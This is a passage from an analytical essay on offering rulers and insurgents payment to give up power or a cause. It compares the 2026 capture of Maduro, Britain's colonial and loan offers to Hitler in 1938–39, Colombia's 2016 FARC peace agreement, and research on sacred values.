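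Loyalty to a cause explains less of Maduro's behavior. He led the socialist movement founded by his predecessor, Hugo Chávez, and after the call he swore "absolute loyalty" to the Venezuelan people, but his reported requests were mostly about legal safety, sanctions and who would follow him. He might have chosen Rodríguez to save the movement, or simply to leave a friend in charge of the prosecutors. Her actions since then suggest that the movement's leaders will bargain over doctrine. According to la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026), she has ordered a valuation of state assets that the government could sell or return to their former owners.

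### The raid and what followed

American forces bombed Caracas and other cities on 3 January 2026 and seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. The Orinoco Tribune, which supports Maduro, reports in *Judge Analisa Torres Takes Over President Nicolás Maduro Case* that more than a hundred people died. The couple have been in a federal jail in Brooklyn since then.

The legal position of Maduro and his wife has worsened. American prosecutors first charged Maduro with narco-terrorism and drug and weapons offences. In October 2026 they added a charge of conspiracy to commit torture, and they allege that he personally approved the methods. The couple pleaded not guilty and claim sovereign immunity. A hearing on that claim is due on 17 December before a new judge, because the previous one died. The trial is set for 14 June 2027. American courts rejected the same defence from Manuel Noriega of Panama,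 whom American troops captured in 1990, partly because the United States had never recognised him as head of state. The United States does not recognise Maduro as president either.

Rodríguez, whom Maduro had reportedly proposed as interim leader, became acting president with Trump's backing, but Maduro did not get the amnesty he wanted. Fortune (2026) noted two days after the raid that Machado, who had supported Trump's pressure, was being left out. She returned to Venezuela only in late October.

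On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections but gave no date. El Espectador's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no anuncia una fecha* describes an American plan to replace the members of the supreme court and the electoral council. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would start a six-month period for calling an election. According to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026), the State Department expects her to vacate the presidency in 2027. Her government wants regional elections first, but Machado rejects holding them first.

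Under the plan, Rodríguez would give up power in stages while she still controls the state, so she can delay each stage. Two days before her speech, Trump proposed making Venezuela the 51st American state, with a governor instead of a president. If he can change the plan that easily, she has less reason to trust any promise about what happens to her after she gives up power.

### The people around the ruler

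A ruler depends on generals, police chiefs and ministers who may lose everything if he leaves, and who can stop him from going or kill him for trying. Mubarak apparently had this danger in mind when he told the Americans that Saddam might well be assassinated. A buyout that covers only the ruler gives these people a strong reason to prevent it.

Suppose ten commanders could each block a ruler's departure, and each independently had a 90% chance of accepting the terms. The chance that all ten would accept is only 35%. If his enemies needed one of the ten to betray him, and each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 65%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the calculation shows why outsiders might prefer to tempt the inner circle rather than the ruler.

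In Iraq, some proposals for Saddam's circle aimed to make it easier for him to leave, and others to get him overthrown. The Emirati plan protected his top aides as well as Saddam, so that they would have less reason to hold him back. In January, Arab governments were reportedly also considering an amnesty for all but 100 top aides, to encourage the rest to overthrow him. The excluded hundred would have had a strong reason to keep him in power. Bush took a harsher line. He told Aznar that the United States had warned Saddam's generals it would treat them as war criminals, though his March speech also promised soldiers instructions on how to avoid attack.

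The Iraqis who stood aside did not do especially well. Danner records that Bush decided in early March 2003 to keep the Iraqi army and use it for reconstruction. His administrators then dissolved it and removed members of Saddam's party from the government. Years later, Bush could not remember why the army had not been kept. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, surrendered in April 2003 and died in custody twelve years later. An Iraqi officer considering desertion would have had to trust a US government that did not carry out its own decisions.

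Maduro's colleagues also had a lot to lose. The United States had indicted several of them and was offering rewards of $25 million each for some of the most senior, including the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello. Trump's reported offer covered only Maduro, his family and perhaps a few people close to him. Maduro may therefore have asked for relief for more than 100 officials because he needed it to get out alive, as well as out of loyalty. If so, Trump was refusing terms without which Maduro could not accept any deal.

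Those officials were in a better position once Maduro was gone. The analyst at RUSI, a British defence institute, said on the day of the raid that Washington would now have to negotiate a deal, such as an amnesty, with Rodríguez and the others still in Caracas, because hundreds of thousands of soldiers and paramilitaries were under arms. Washington had refused to bargain over Maduro's circle while he was president, but it needed that circle to run the country after he left. Deputies elsewhere may conclude that they can do better by letting a foreign power take their leader than by helping him negotiate an exit.

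## Britain's colonial and economic offers to Hitler, 1938 and 1939

Saddam Hussein and Nicolás Maduro received their offers from a much stronger enemy, but Britain made its offers to Adolf Hitler while Germany was rearming fast and Britain was trying to avoid a war. Britain was willing to discuss colonies, markets, raw materials and credit if Hitler stopped changing Europe's borders by force. It did not ask him to leave office, so he would have kept his army, and Britain would have had to trust him to keep the agreement.

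### A share of Africa

After the First World War the victors took over Germany's African colonies and ran them under League of Nations supervision. On 3 March 1938 the British ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, presented Hitler with a plan that the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had worked out himself. According to History News Network's *When Europeans Contemplated Turning over Africans to Nazis*, the plan was for the European powers to pool all of Africa from the fifth parallel down to the Zambezi and divide it again among the interested states, including Germany. Each state would govern its portion under common economic and humanitarian rules.

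Henderson described the meeting in a 1940 memoir (republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019). He told Hitler that he was not proposing a bargain, but asked what Germany would contribute to peace in Europe. Britain wanted limits on armaments and bombing, and a peaceful settlement of Germany's disputes with Austria and Czechoslovakia.

Hitler asked why Britain did not simply return the old colonies. But he said the colonial question could wait four, six, eight or even ten years, and he spent much of the meeting complaining about British newspapers and British interference in Central Europe. He said Germany would have to fight if Britain opposed a just settlement in Austria. He promised a written reply on colonies, but Henderson never received one. German troops entered Austria nine days after the meeting.

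Henderson wrote partly to defend his own record, but Hitler's other statements that year support Henderson's conclusion that Hitler had no interest in colonies. The Evening Post's *German Colonies* (1938) reports that he told Chamberlain in September that colonies were an awkward question but not a matter for war. According to Papers Past's *No Transfer*, he and his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, told a South African minister in November that the problem was of no immediate consequence.

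The people who lived in these territories had no say in the plan. A member of the League commission that supervised the former German colonies objected that governments could no longer hand colonial people around "like cattle". Britain was trying to settle a dispute between strong states with other people's land, as Spain and Portugal had done at Tordesillas.

### The talks with Helmut Wohlthat

By the summer of 1939 Hitler had taken Austria, the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia and then Prague. Britain had promised to defend Poland, his likely next target, and was negotiating an alliance with the Soviet Union. The immediate dispute was over Danzig, a mostly German city on the Baltic that the League of Nations protected and Poland relied on as a port.

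Helmut Wohlthat was a senior official in the Four-Year Plan office, through which Hermann Göring, the second most powerful man in Germany, was preparing the economy for war. He had friends in the British government and often came to London on trade business. In July 1939 he came for a whaling conference. Metzmacher (1966), in *Deutsch-englische Ausgleichsbemühungen im Sommer 1939*, reconstructs what happened during that visit from both governments' records and interviews with Wohlthat.

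On 18 July Wohlthat saw Horace Wilson, Chamberlain's closest adviser, and they discussed a broad settlement between Britain and Germany. Wilson offered him a meeting with Chamberlain that day or the next, but Wohlthat declined because he had no official mandate to negotiate. Two days later he saw Robert Hudson, the junior minister for overseas trade, who talked about developing markets together in Russia, China and the colonies. When Wohlthat asked about capital, Hudson said Germany could expect British and American help if Hitler showed he was ready to disarm.

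Wohlthat then wrote a programme for formal negotiations. Both countries would renounce aggression and limit their arms. Britain would not interfere in Greater Germany, which Wohlthat took to include Germany's area of economic influence in eastern and south-eastern Europe. The two countries would also make agreements on raw materials, export markets, German debts and credits for the German central bank. He proposed that the colonial powers jointly administer most of tropical Africa, an idea he took from the international customs service in old China.

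The British and German records of these talks differ on almost every point that matters:

| Point | German records | British records |
|---|---|---|
| The programme as a whole | Wilson accepted it on 3 August as a basis for negotiation | Wilson's notes leave it out |
| Poland | Wilson said that a non-aggression pact would let Britain escape its promise to Poland | Hudson hinted that Danzig's status would matter less in a disarmed Europe |
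| Africa | Hudson and Wohlthat discussed joint administration | Hudson ruled out returning the colonies but thought some other settlement possible |
| Who wanted the talks | The British | The Germans |

Both sides had reasons to distort their accounts of the talks. Wohlthat and the German ambassador, Herbert von Dirksen, wanted Berlin to take the offer seriously, so they presented many of Wohlthat's own ideas as British. British officials had to avoid looking like appeasers so soon after Hitler had taken Prague. Metzmacher thinks Wilson acted for Chamberlain and probably kept some of what he said out of the files. If so, Hitler's government received a generous offer that Britain could disown at any time.

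### How the loan reached the newspapers

Within two days of Hudson's conversation, several London papers reported that Britain had offered Germany a loan of £1 billion to pay for disarmament. That was roughly what the British government spent in a year. The Evening Post (1939) reported that officials called the story "fantastic". Hudson then told the Daily Telegraph that he had put a peace loan plan to Wohlthat, but in a personal capacity and without naming a figure (*No Sum Mentioned*, Papers Past).

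On 24 July the Labour politician Arthur Greenwood asked Chamberlain in Parliament to confirm that the government did not intend to start talks that might look like "bribery to Herr Hitler". Chamberlain agreed and said that nobody had proposed a loan, that no other minister had known of Hudson's conversation, and that Wilson had discussed none of these matters with Wohlthat (Hansard, 1939). That last claim is hard to reconcile with the German record. *Eighty years ago, Britain offers the Germans (secretly) an immense loan* (Phillips, 2019) explains that Wilson could excuse the meeting by claiming that he was still the government's economic adviser.

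Nobody established who had leaked the story. Hudson blamed Wohlthat or the German embassy, and the Daily Express also blamed Wohlthat. Wohlthat said Hudson had talked too freely at dinner, in high spirits and with a journalist present. A week later Chamberlain still had no answer for Parliament.

The leak made secret talks much harder to continue, but on 3 August Wilson spent two hours with Dirksen and asked what Hitler had decided about Wohlthat's report and what the next step should be. He suggested continuing in Switzerland.

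Hitler may never have read the report. When Dirksen went to Berlin on 14 August to find out, Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official at the foreign ministry, made a dismissive gesture and said the leadership had taken the proposals as another sign of British weakness. On 20 August a German press official in London told Wilson that Germany was not interested.

### The economic theory of appeasement

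Appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Germany to avoid war, had many motives, including fear of bombing and memories of the last war. The offers of colonies and credit depended on the idea that economic need would drive Germany to war. Germany had to import food and raw materials, but it was short of foreign currency, and other countries' tariffs made it harder to earn more by exporting. On this view, Germany would eventually take what it needed by force if it had no colonies or trade, but would lose its reason to fight if it had secure access to materials and markets.

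Charles Bewley, the Irish envoy in Berlin, told his government that he saw no reason for the world to be in danger of war if the powers settled the question of colonies and raw materials fairly. Hjalmar Schacht, who ran the German central bank and for a time the economics ministry, made the same case to British, French and American officials throughout the mid-1930s. Chamberlain had some excuse for believing that Germany wanted colonies, because prominent Germans repeatedly told him so.

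Wohlthat confirmed part of the theory when he told Hudson that Germany could not carry the cost of its armaments much longer and needed an agreement soon. But when Hudson asked whether economic considerations affected German policy, Wohlthat said that they mattered to the ministries and to business but had hardly any effect on Hitler's decisions. Britain's best-informed German contact had therefore told a minister that the offer probably appealed to the wrong motive.

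The government had older warnings too. A Cabinet paper in the Jewish Virtual Library collects reports on Germany from 1933 to 1935. Its author thought that, read as a series, they showed Hitler steadily pursuing a policy along "pre-ordained lines". Frank Ashton-Gwatkin, who headed the Foreign Office's economic section and had favoured economic concessions, told Wohlthat in June that Britain could not make an economic agreement with Germany if it kept rearming.

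His objection points to a flaw in the loan idea. Germany was short of foreign currency largely because it was importing materials for weapons, so a loan without disarmament would have paid for more weapons. Lending in return for disarmament would have relieved the shortage, but Hitler would have had to give up the army he had been building.

### Why colonies and credit were the wrong payment

In *Mein Kampf*, published in two volumes in 1925 and 1926, Hitler wrote that Germany should give up its old pursuit of colonies and trade, and instead take land in the east, mainly from Russia, as "living space." He regarded the Germans as a superior race that needed more land to feed itself and grow, and the Slavs who lived there as people to subdue or remove.

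In November 1937, four months before Henderson brought him the African plan, Hitler told a small meeting of ministers and commanders that Germany could find the space it needed only in Europe, and only by force. His adjutant wrote the record of that meeting a few days later. In May 1939, according to another adjutant's notes, he told his commanders that the quarrel with Poland was about living space and food, and that Danzig was a side issue. He warned against accepting colonies as a gift, because they would not solve the food problem and an enemy could blockade them.

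This is why the offers did not appeal to Hitler. Germany could reach tropical Africa and the export markets that Hudson described only by sea routes that the British navy could close, and Germans remembered going hungry under the British blockade of 1914 to 1918. Chamberlain saw trade as a substitute for conquest, but Hitler saw it as the kind of dependence that conquest was meant to end. The German historian Walther Hofer, whom Metzmacher follows here, argues that Hitler refused on principle to give up political or military aims for economic gain, and that the British proposals must have looked to him almost like an attempted bribe.

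Hitler was an ideological ruler and, in Wintrobe's terms, a totalitarian one. But a payment to an ideological ruler can also fail for reasons other than his ideology, and three of those reasons apply here.

### Vagueness, force and time

The offers were vague, and Hitler had good reason to doubt that Britain would deliver. Henderson's plan named no territory that Germany would get. The Daily Mail reported at the time that London was still studying Germany's claim and could not yet propose a definite plan, according to Papers Past's *Germany's Aim for Colonies*. In 1939 the proposals came from an adviser and a junior minister, and Chamberlain then publicly disowned them.

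But a ruler who wants what is on offer usually asks for details. Hitler could easily have sent the written reply he had promised, or let Wohlthat answer Wilson's questions. The vagueness of the offers therefore does not explain his silence very well, though it might have explained a demand for better terms.

Hitler had stronger reason to think that he could win more by force or the threat of it. Between March 1938 and March 1939 he gained Austria, the Czech borderlands, Prague and the Baltic port of Memel without a war. At a conference on 14 August 1939 he told his generals that Britain had commitments all over the world and had not finished rearming. He said that the men who had given way at Munich in 1938 would not risk fighting, and that Britain would have given Poland money if it were serious. Like Saddam, he badly misjudged an enemy that had publicly stated its intentions. Britain declared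 war on 3 September.

The offers probably made this mistake worse, because an offer can persuade a ruler that he does not need to accept it. Suppose Hitler valued a settlement at 70% of what he would gain by taking Poland unopposed, put the chance that Britain would stand aside at 60%, and counted a war with Britain as worth nothing. He should then have settled. But if the offer convinced him that Britain was afraid, and raised his estimate to 80%, he should have refused. The numbers are invented, but Weizsäcker's remark suggests that Berlin reasoned in roughly this way.

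Chamberlain saw that he had to combine a threat with an offer. In a letter of 30 July he wrote that Germany had to learn both that it could not win a war without exhausting itself and that it would get fair treatment if it stopped trying to force concessions. This was a sound plan for lowering a ruler's outside option while offering him more, but it was hard to carry out through secret messages, because Dirksen's repeated reports that London wanted an agreement weakened his equally frequent warnings that it would fight.

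Hitler also thought that time was against him. In 1937 he had said that Germany must act by 1943 to 1945, since its lead in armaments would then shrink. On 22 August 1939 he told his commanders that the economy could hold out for only a few more years, and that his one fear was a last-minute proposal of mediation. This resembles Fearon's account of preventive war. The British hoped to relieve Germany's economic pressure, which was real, but Hitler saw it as a reason to attack sooner.

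Each of these explanations depends at least partly on Hitler's doctrine. Time was against him only because he intended to fight for land, and a German government content with trade would have had no such deadline.

### Göring's interest in a deal

Göring had told Wohlthat to go ahead with the talks, on condition that he spoke as a private person and did not provoke Ribbentrop, who was hostile to any deal with Britain. Göring's aide later recalled that Göring was very impressed by Wohlthat's report, but the Swedish businessman Birger Dahlerus, who was carrying messages between Göring and the British, heard him call some of the proposals completely absurd. Metzmacher suggests that Göring may have warmed to the proposals once he had read the full text.

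About a week before the invasion of Poland, Göring gloomily told the same aide that Hitler had sharply rejected his warnings that Britain would not stay neutral. Metzmacher doubts that Göring pressed these warnings very hard.

Göring loved luxury and would have been a more natural candidate for a buyout, but he did not oppose expansion. At a party in March 1938, on the night German troops were moving into Austria, he defended the operation to Henderson. He seems to have differed from Hitler mainly in wanting gains that Britain would tolerate, whereas Hitler was willing to risk war with Britain. But paying Göring would have achieved little unless he had been ready to remove Hitler, and nothing in his conduct that summer suggests that he was.

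### Whether ideology defeated the offer

In the mid-1920s, when Hitler first set out his aim of taking land in the east, he had recently left prison and led a small party with no prospect of governing, so confidence that he would succeed cannot explain the aim. This is good evidence that doctrine determined which offers he would value, and that more colonies or a larger loan would not have helped. Some other bargain might still have attracted him.

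In the same weeks that Hitler ignored Wilson, he was bargaining eagerly with Joseph Stalin. In March 1938 he had told Henderson that any agreement with the Soviet Union was worthless. On 23 August 1939 the two governments signed a non-aggression pact, with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. To be free to attack Poland, Hitler let Stalin have part of the region he wanted for German settlement. Earlier he had abandoned the Germans of South Tyrol to keep Italy friendly. An ideological ruler can evidently trade one part of his doctrine for another, at least for a time.

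But the pact with Stalin differed from the British offers in more than what Hitler would receive. Stalin delivered at once and left Hitler free to use the German army, while Britain asked him not to use it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Hitler disliked what Britain offered, the condition attached to it, or both.

In late August 1939 Hitler sent Britain a message, part of which the National Library of New Zealand reproduces, promising a large offer once he had settled the Polish question. He would guarantee the British Empire, and his colonial demands would be limited and negotiable. The message suggests that he still had some use for colonies but would not postpone Poland to get them. Britain might have got an agreement by abandoning Poland, but only for as long as Hitler chose to keep it. He broke his Munich promises within six months and invaded the Soviet Union less than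 two years after signing the pact with Stalin.

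## Colombia's 2016 agreement with the FARC

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) fought for more than fifty years to make Colombia a communist state, but in 2016 it agreed to disarm in return for terms that included fairly little money. Hitler, by contrast, ignored Britain's offers of colonies and credit, which did nothing for the conquest he wanted. The FARC's agreement suggests that some ideological actors can be bought off.

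### What the FARC had and what it wanted

Communist peasants founded the FARC in 1964, after the army attacked the armed farming settlement they had built at Marquetalia. They wanted land for peasants and, eventually, a revolution. *Colombia's new government* (Lederer, 2026) estimates that the war killed more than 220,000 people and displaced nearly 6 million. Other estimates of the deaths are about twice as high.

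At its peak, around 2000, the FARC had nearly 20,000 fighters. It taxed people and settled their disputes across large parts of the countryside, but it never held a big city or came close to taking the capital.

The FARC paid for the war largely through kidnapping and drugs, first by taxing coca growers and later by trading in coca paste and cocaine. Estimates of its drug income vary too widely to be very useful. The money helped the FARC grow and gave regional commanders their own income, but whether it changed what the leaders wanted is less clear. Under the 2016 agreement, the FARC had to leave the drug trade and surrender its assets to compensate victims. By June 2026 the state agency that manages those assets had reported the handover complete, according to the United Nations (2026), though many Colombians doubt that the FARC declared everything.

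A drug cartel would have found these terms poor, except for the one that protected FARC members from extradition for crimes committed before they signed. That protection could be worth more than cash to a trafficker wanted in the United States.

### What the agreement gave

Secret contacts led to formal talks in Havana from late 2012. Political representation was one of the last obstacles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia, FARC rebels announce accord to end 5-decade war* (2016). The main terms gave the FARC and its cause very different kinds of benefit:

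| Term | What the state promised | Kind of payment | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats in Congress | Five in each house for two four-year terms | Voice for the cause, and a salary for ten members | Ended in July, as agreed |
| Reduced sentences | At most eight years of restricted liberty and work for victims, without prison, for those who promptly confessed to grave crimes | Personal safety | First sentences in September 2025 |
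| Land reform | 3 million hectares for peasants with little or no land, within 12 years | The cause | About 370,000 hectares delivered |
| Stipends | 90% of the minimum wage for two years, plus grants for small businesses | Money | Some still paid, but about 2,600 people lost theirs in February |
| Rights for the opposition | Legal protections, and seats in Congress for the runners-up in presidential elections | The cause, and anyone else in opposition | In use |

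The stipends were modest, at 90% of the minimum wage, but the FARC had not paid its fighters wages, so for many of them this was more cash than they had received during the war.

Land reform was the FARC's oldest demand, and most of the people who stood to gain from it had never been members. Noticias LatAm's *A diez años del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026) reports that President Abelardo de la Espriella, who opposes the agreement, puts total spending on it over ten years at about $50.8 billion. Much of that probably went on roads and schools that the countryside needed anyway. Even if all 14,000 or so former members had drawn $250 a month for nine years, their stipends would have cost about $380 million, less than 1% of his figure.

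### The voters who refused to pay

On 2 October 2016 Colombians rejected the first version of the agreement by 50.2% to 49.8%, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of nearly 13 million. Many opponents objected that men responsible for kidnappings and massacres would go to Congress instead of prison.

The two sides renegotiated within weeks. According to El País' *Comunes, el partido surgido de las FARC, desaparece* (2026), the FARC's leaders accepted 58 of the 60 changes that the No campaign's spokesmen had asked for, but treated political participation as non-negotiable throughout the talks. They kept the ten seats, and their commanders kept the right to hold office while serving a sentence. President Juan Manuel Santos signed the new text on 24 November and had Congress approve it without a second referendum.

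This episode is the best evidence of what the FARC's leaders valued, because the terms changed and they had to decide again what to accept. They gave way on almost everything except political representation. If they had mainly wanted money or a quiet retirement, they could have traded their seats in Congress for more of either. Their motives were not purely ideological, though, since ten of them would hold those seats, at a salary of roughly forty times the minimum wage.

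Going through Congress saved the agreement but left it with a weakness, because half the voters had rejected it and there was no second referendum. De la Espriella now calls the text "spurious", according to El Espectador's *10 años del Acuerdo Final y la deuda acumulada de tres gobiernos* (2026).

### Whether the army forced the settlement

Many Colombians credit the army, rather than the agreement's terms, for the FARC's decision to make peace. From 2002 President Álvaro Uribe expanded the armed forces with American money, helicopters and intelligence, and drove the guerrillas out of the more populated areas. Military operations killed three members of the FARC's ruling council between 2008 and 2011, and by 2012 the group had lost more than half its fighters.

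The government kept up military pressure on the FARC during the talks. Under the ground rules listed in ILA American Branch's *The Columbian Peace Agreement* (2022), it neither withdrew from any territory nor suspended military operations. In an earlier attempt, from 1999 to 2002, the government had pulled its troops out of an area the size of Switzerland. The FARC, then near its peak, used the area to recruit and hold hostages, and conceded almost nothing.

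The agreement fits the acceptance condition well. Suppose the FARC's leaders valued taking over the state at 100 and thought they had a 1% chance of doing it. Fighting on was worth 1 to them. If they valued the seats and the land reform together at 3 and thought there was a 50% chance that the state would deliver them, the agreement was worth 1.5, so they should have signed. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even an actor with linear preferences will accept a small share once it has almost no chance of winning.

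But the FARC could probably have survived for decades on drug money in remote areas, as the smaller National Liberation Army (ELN) has done against the same armed forces. Battlefield losses also don't explain why the leaders held out for seats in Congress after giving way on so much else. Most likely, military pressure made them willing to settle, and their politics determined what they would accept in return. Chamberlain had hoped to combine a threat and an offer like this in 1939, but Hitler expected to win.

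### Who disarmed and who went back to war

More than 13,600 FARC members laid down their arms, according to MercoPress' *El acuerdo de paz de Colombia cumple diez años* (2026), and in 2017 Colombia had its lowest murder rate in over three decades. Other counts of those who disarmed range from 13,000 to 14,300, partly because some include militia members and prisoners. About 85% of the people the state accredited as former members remain within the law, according to Navarro's *A diez años del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026). The other 15% probably include many who died or lost touch with the programme, so the share who returned to war should be below 15%.

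Some commanders never accepted the agreement. One of them, known as Iván Mordisco, kept his fighters in the field and now leads much of an armed network called the Central General Staff. Others signed and then changed their minds. On 29 August 2019 Iván Márquez, who had been the FARC's chief negotiator in Havana, announced a new guerrilla group, the Segunda Marquetalia. He and his colleagues accused the state of breaking the agreement and failing to protect former fighters from murder.

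Márquez had never taken up the Senate seat reserved for him. He went into hiding after the police arrested another negotiator, Jesús Santrich, in April 2018 on American charges of conspiring to export cocaine. The alleged crime took place after the agreement, so the agreement's protection from extradition might not have covered it. Santrich said the case was a trap. A court eventually freed him, and he took his seat in the lower house in June 2019 but vanished within weeks. A seat in Congress was not enough to keep Márquez in the peace process, whether the charge was true and some leaders still preferred drug money to politics, or it was false and they had good reason to think that their legal safety was worthless.

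### A payer too weak to keep its promise

The FARC had tried legal politics before, when it helped found a party, the Patriotic Union, during peace talks in 1985. Over the next two decades, paramilitaries, drug traffickers and state agents killed several thousand of the party's members. The FARC's leaders therefore knew that they could be killed if they left the jungle to enter politics.

Between the signing of the agreement and 26 September 2026, the UN Verification Mission in Colombia verified 501 killings of former FARC members, 185 attempted killings and 56 forced disappearances, according to Infobae's *La ONU critica la falta de detalles del gobierno colombiano* (2026). Colombia's ombudsman counts 521 deaths. On the UN's figure, about one former member in 28 has been killed, and the yearly rate is roughly fourteen times the national murder rate of about 25 per 100,000. Part of that gap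 would exist without any agreement, because most former members are men and many live in dangerous regions. The UN mission counted 45 killings in 2025, 36% more than the year before, but only 13 in the first nine months of 2026.

Armed groups, including the FARC's own dissidents, seem to have committed most of these murders. Prosecutors had obtained 109 convictions by June 2026, but only five were for ordering an attack. Acemoglu's commitment problem concerns a payer who later prefers to cheat. Colombia's government often wanted to protect the people who had disarmed, but it did not control the places where they lived. A power-holder considering a buyout therefore has to judge whether the payers will still be able to keep their word, as well as whether they will want to.

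Land reform ran into the same weakness. By June 2026 the state had delivered about 370,000 of the promised 3 million hectares, only 114,000 of them with full legal title. MercoPress reports that the state auditor expects the rest to take about 400 years. At the average rate since 2016, delivering all 3 million hectares would take about 80 years, or about 250 if only land with title counts. A related promise, to give legal title to people already farming 7 million hectares, is more than half complete. Rural poverty also fell from 38.6% to 22.4% between 2018 and 2025, on a measure that includes schooling and housing as well as income, but it is hard to know how much the agreement contributed.

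The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, which tracks all 578 provisions of the agreement, found 36% complete in November 2025, up from 30% after the first five years. The seats in Congress were easy to deliver because they required little more than a constitutional amendment. Land reform required years of work by surveyors, courts and soldiers in remote districts, as well as money, and by then the FARC could no longer threaten the state.

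### The third government

In 2017 Congress amended the constitution to require the state to carry out the agreement in good faith for three full presidential terms. The third term began on 7 August 2026, when De la Espriella took office after winning by less than one percentage point. He has cut the budgets of institutions the agreement created. On 9 November the Constitutional Court ordered him to protect what Santos's government had agreed with the FARC. India's Supreme Court similarly protected the princes in 1970, but the Indian government then had the votes to change the constitution.

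The outside monitor depended on the government it was monitoring. In October 2026 the UN Security Council renewed its verification mission in Colombia for a year but, at the government's request, removed rural reform from the mission's duties, as Infobae's *ONU renovó hasta 2027 la Misión de Verificación en Colombia* (2026) reports.

The government argues that the agreement never brought peace. In October its foreign minister told the Security Council that more than 132,000 people had died by violence since the signing and that armed groups had grown from 6,000 members to almost 30,000. Lederer notes that nobody could independently verify these figures. Colombia's ordinary murder rate would produce close to that many deaths in ten years, so the total is weak evidence about the war. Later that month the country's ambassador told the Council that the armed groups had 20,420 members in 2016.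 The difference between the two starting figures is about the number of FARC members who disarmed, which suggests that the foreign minister did not count the FARC.

The armed groups did grow, but much of the growth came late. Bohemia's *Colombia, diez años de paz por cumplir* (2026) cites security-force counts that rise from 15,120 in December 2022 to 29,062 in July 2026. The state was slow to move into the areas the FARC had left, and the ELN, the dissidents and a large drug-trafficking organisation now fight over them. The buyout removed one armed group, but coca and illegal gold still fund others.

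### Sentences without prison

The agreement created a special court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, which took about seven years to issue its first sentences. On 16 September 2025 it held seven surviving FARC commanders responsible for more than 21,000 kidnappings. All had pleaded guilty, according to Colombia Reports' *Colombia’s war crimes tribunal sentences former FARC chiefs* (2025). They must spend eight years helping to find the bodies of missing people, clearing landmines and taking part in symbolic acts of reparation. This was the maximum sentence the agreement allowed.

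Ingrid Betancourt, a former presidential candidate whom the FARC held for more than six years, said the ruling left her "outraged, humiliated, mocked". In *A Milestone for Transitional Justice in Colombia* (2025), the International Center for Transitional Justice called the ruling a turning point and pointed out that the accused had appeared before the court regularly for eight years. Victims got more from this arrangement than Chile's victims got from its amnesty, which required nothing of the people it protected.

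The court also tries soldiers. Its first two judgments, issued the same week, covered 19 people, 12 of them from the armed forces. Officers who have confessed now depend on the same law as the FARC, so a government that wanted to abolish the court would have to expose soldiers to trial in ordinary courts. This probably protects the FARC's commanders better than the state's goodwill does, although it won't prevent budget cuts.

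### Paying in political voice

The ten seats differ from an ordinary buyout because they gave the FARC a guaranteed way to pursue its cause without weapons. The state did not ask the group to renounce that cause or trade it for money, so a believer can accept the seats without feeling that he has sold a sacred value.

The guaranteed seats made up only about 3.5% of Congress, so the other parties could still outvote them. According to NTN24's *Víctimas de secuestro de las Farc piden ser reconocidas con curules* (2026), Betancourt complains that the party also received 5 billion pesos a year (about $1.4 million) in state funding without having won any votes.

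The FARC's party, later renamed Comunes, did badly in elections from the start. It won about 85,000 votes across both houses in 2018 and fewer in 2022. In March 2026 it had to compete without guaranteed seats for the first time. According to Caracol Radio's *CNE oficializó pérdida de personería jurídica del Partido Comunes* (2026), its coalition needed 584,362 votes for the Senate and won 114,722, about 0.6% of the total. Comunes lost all its seats, and then its legal status and state funding.

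Comunes' leaders partly blame the state. Senator Julián Gallo complained in El Espectador's *Comunes, sin curules* that successive governments never delivered the political reform that was supposed to help new parties compete. The larger left-wing party, the Pacto Histórico, had also refused to take Comunes' candidates. The political scientist Yann Basset, quoted in Expreso's *Las FARC pierden la batalla electoral* (2026), thinks a merger would have been hard for Comunes anyway, because the FARC had always justified its existence by claiming that the system shut it out. But the party was never likely to be popular, because the FARC had kidnapped thousands of people.

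The FARC's leaders may have overestimated their popular support, as people who claim to fight for the masses easily do. If so, the mistake made a settlement easier, whereas a ruler's overconfidence about winning a war makes one harder. A movement that overestimates its popularity will overvalue the chance to compete for votes, which the other side can offer at little risk.

Some of what the agreement gave the cause outlasted the party. In June 2026 Iván Cepeda, the Pacto Histórico's candidate, lost the presidential election with 48.7% of the vote, but the agreement's provisions for the opposition let him take a Senate seat as runner-up. Disarmament may also have helped Gustavo Petro become Colombia's first left-wing president of modern times four years earlier, by making it harder to associate the left with guerrillas. Someone who cares more about the cause than about his own party may value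 these gains more than ten seats.

### Why a ruler would be harder to pay this way

The FARC was asking for a place in a political system it had been absent from. A ruler already controls the whole system, so giving up power in exchange for the same ten seats would be a huge loss to him. Pinochet's allies received a larger block of seats in the Senate than the FARC did, and he still tried to stay in office.

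The promises to the FARC also came from a strong state, with a constitution, courts and an army that obeyed the president. When a ruler controls all of these himself, the people trying to buy him out can only promise what they will do after he has gone. The FARC also had little prospect of winning power after fifty years of trying, whereas an ideological ruler already holds it. Colombia is therefore good evidence that believers will settle when they are losing, but it tells us very little about whether they would settle when they are winning.

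The order of events matters too. The FARC handed over its weapons in 2017. By the time it learned how few votes it had, in 2018, it could no longer do much about the result. An ideological ruler might also agree to an election because he is sure that the people love him, but he would still command the army when the votes were counted and could use it to reject a loss.

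## Experiments on paying people to give up a cause

The FARC's leaders gave way on nearly everything except political representation, but nobody could repeat the talks with more money on offer to see whether they would have given that up for money too. Psychologists can run a similar test by describing a peace deal to one group of people and the same deal with an added payment to another, then comparing the reactions. In several of these experiments, the people most committed to a cause were angrier when the deal included a payment.

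### Why the price itself offends

The usual definition of sacred values comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value sacred when a moral community treats it as infinitely important, so its members won't compare it with ordinary goods, let alone exchange it for them. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

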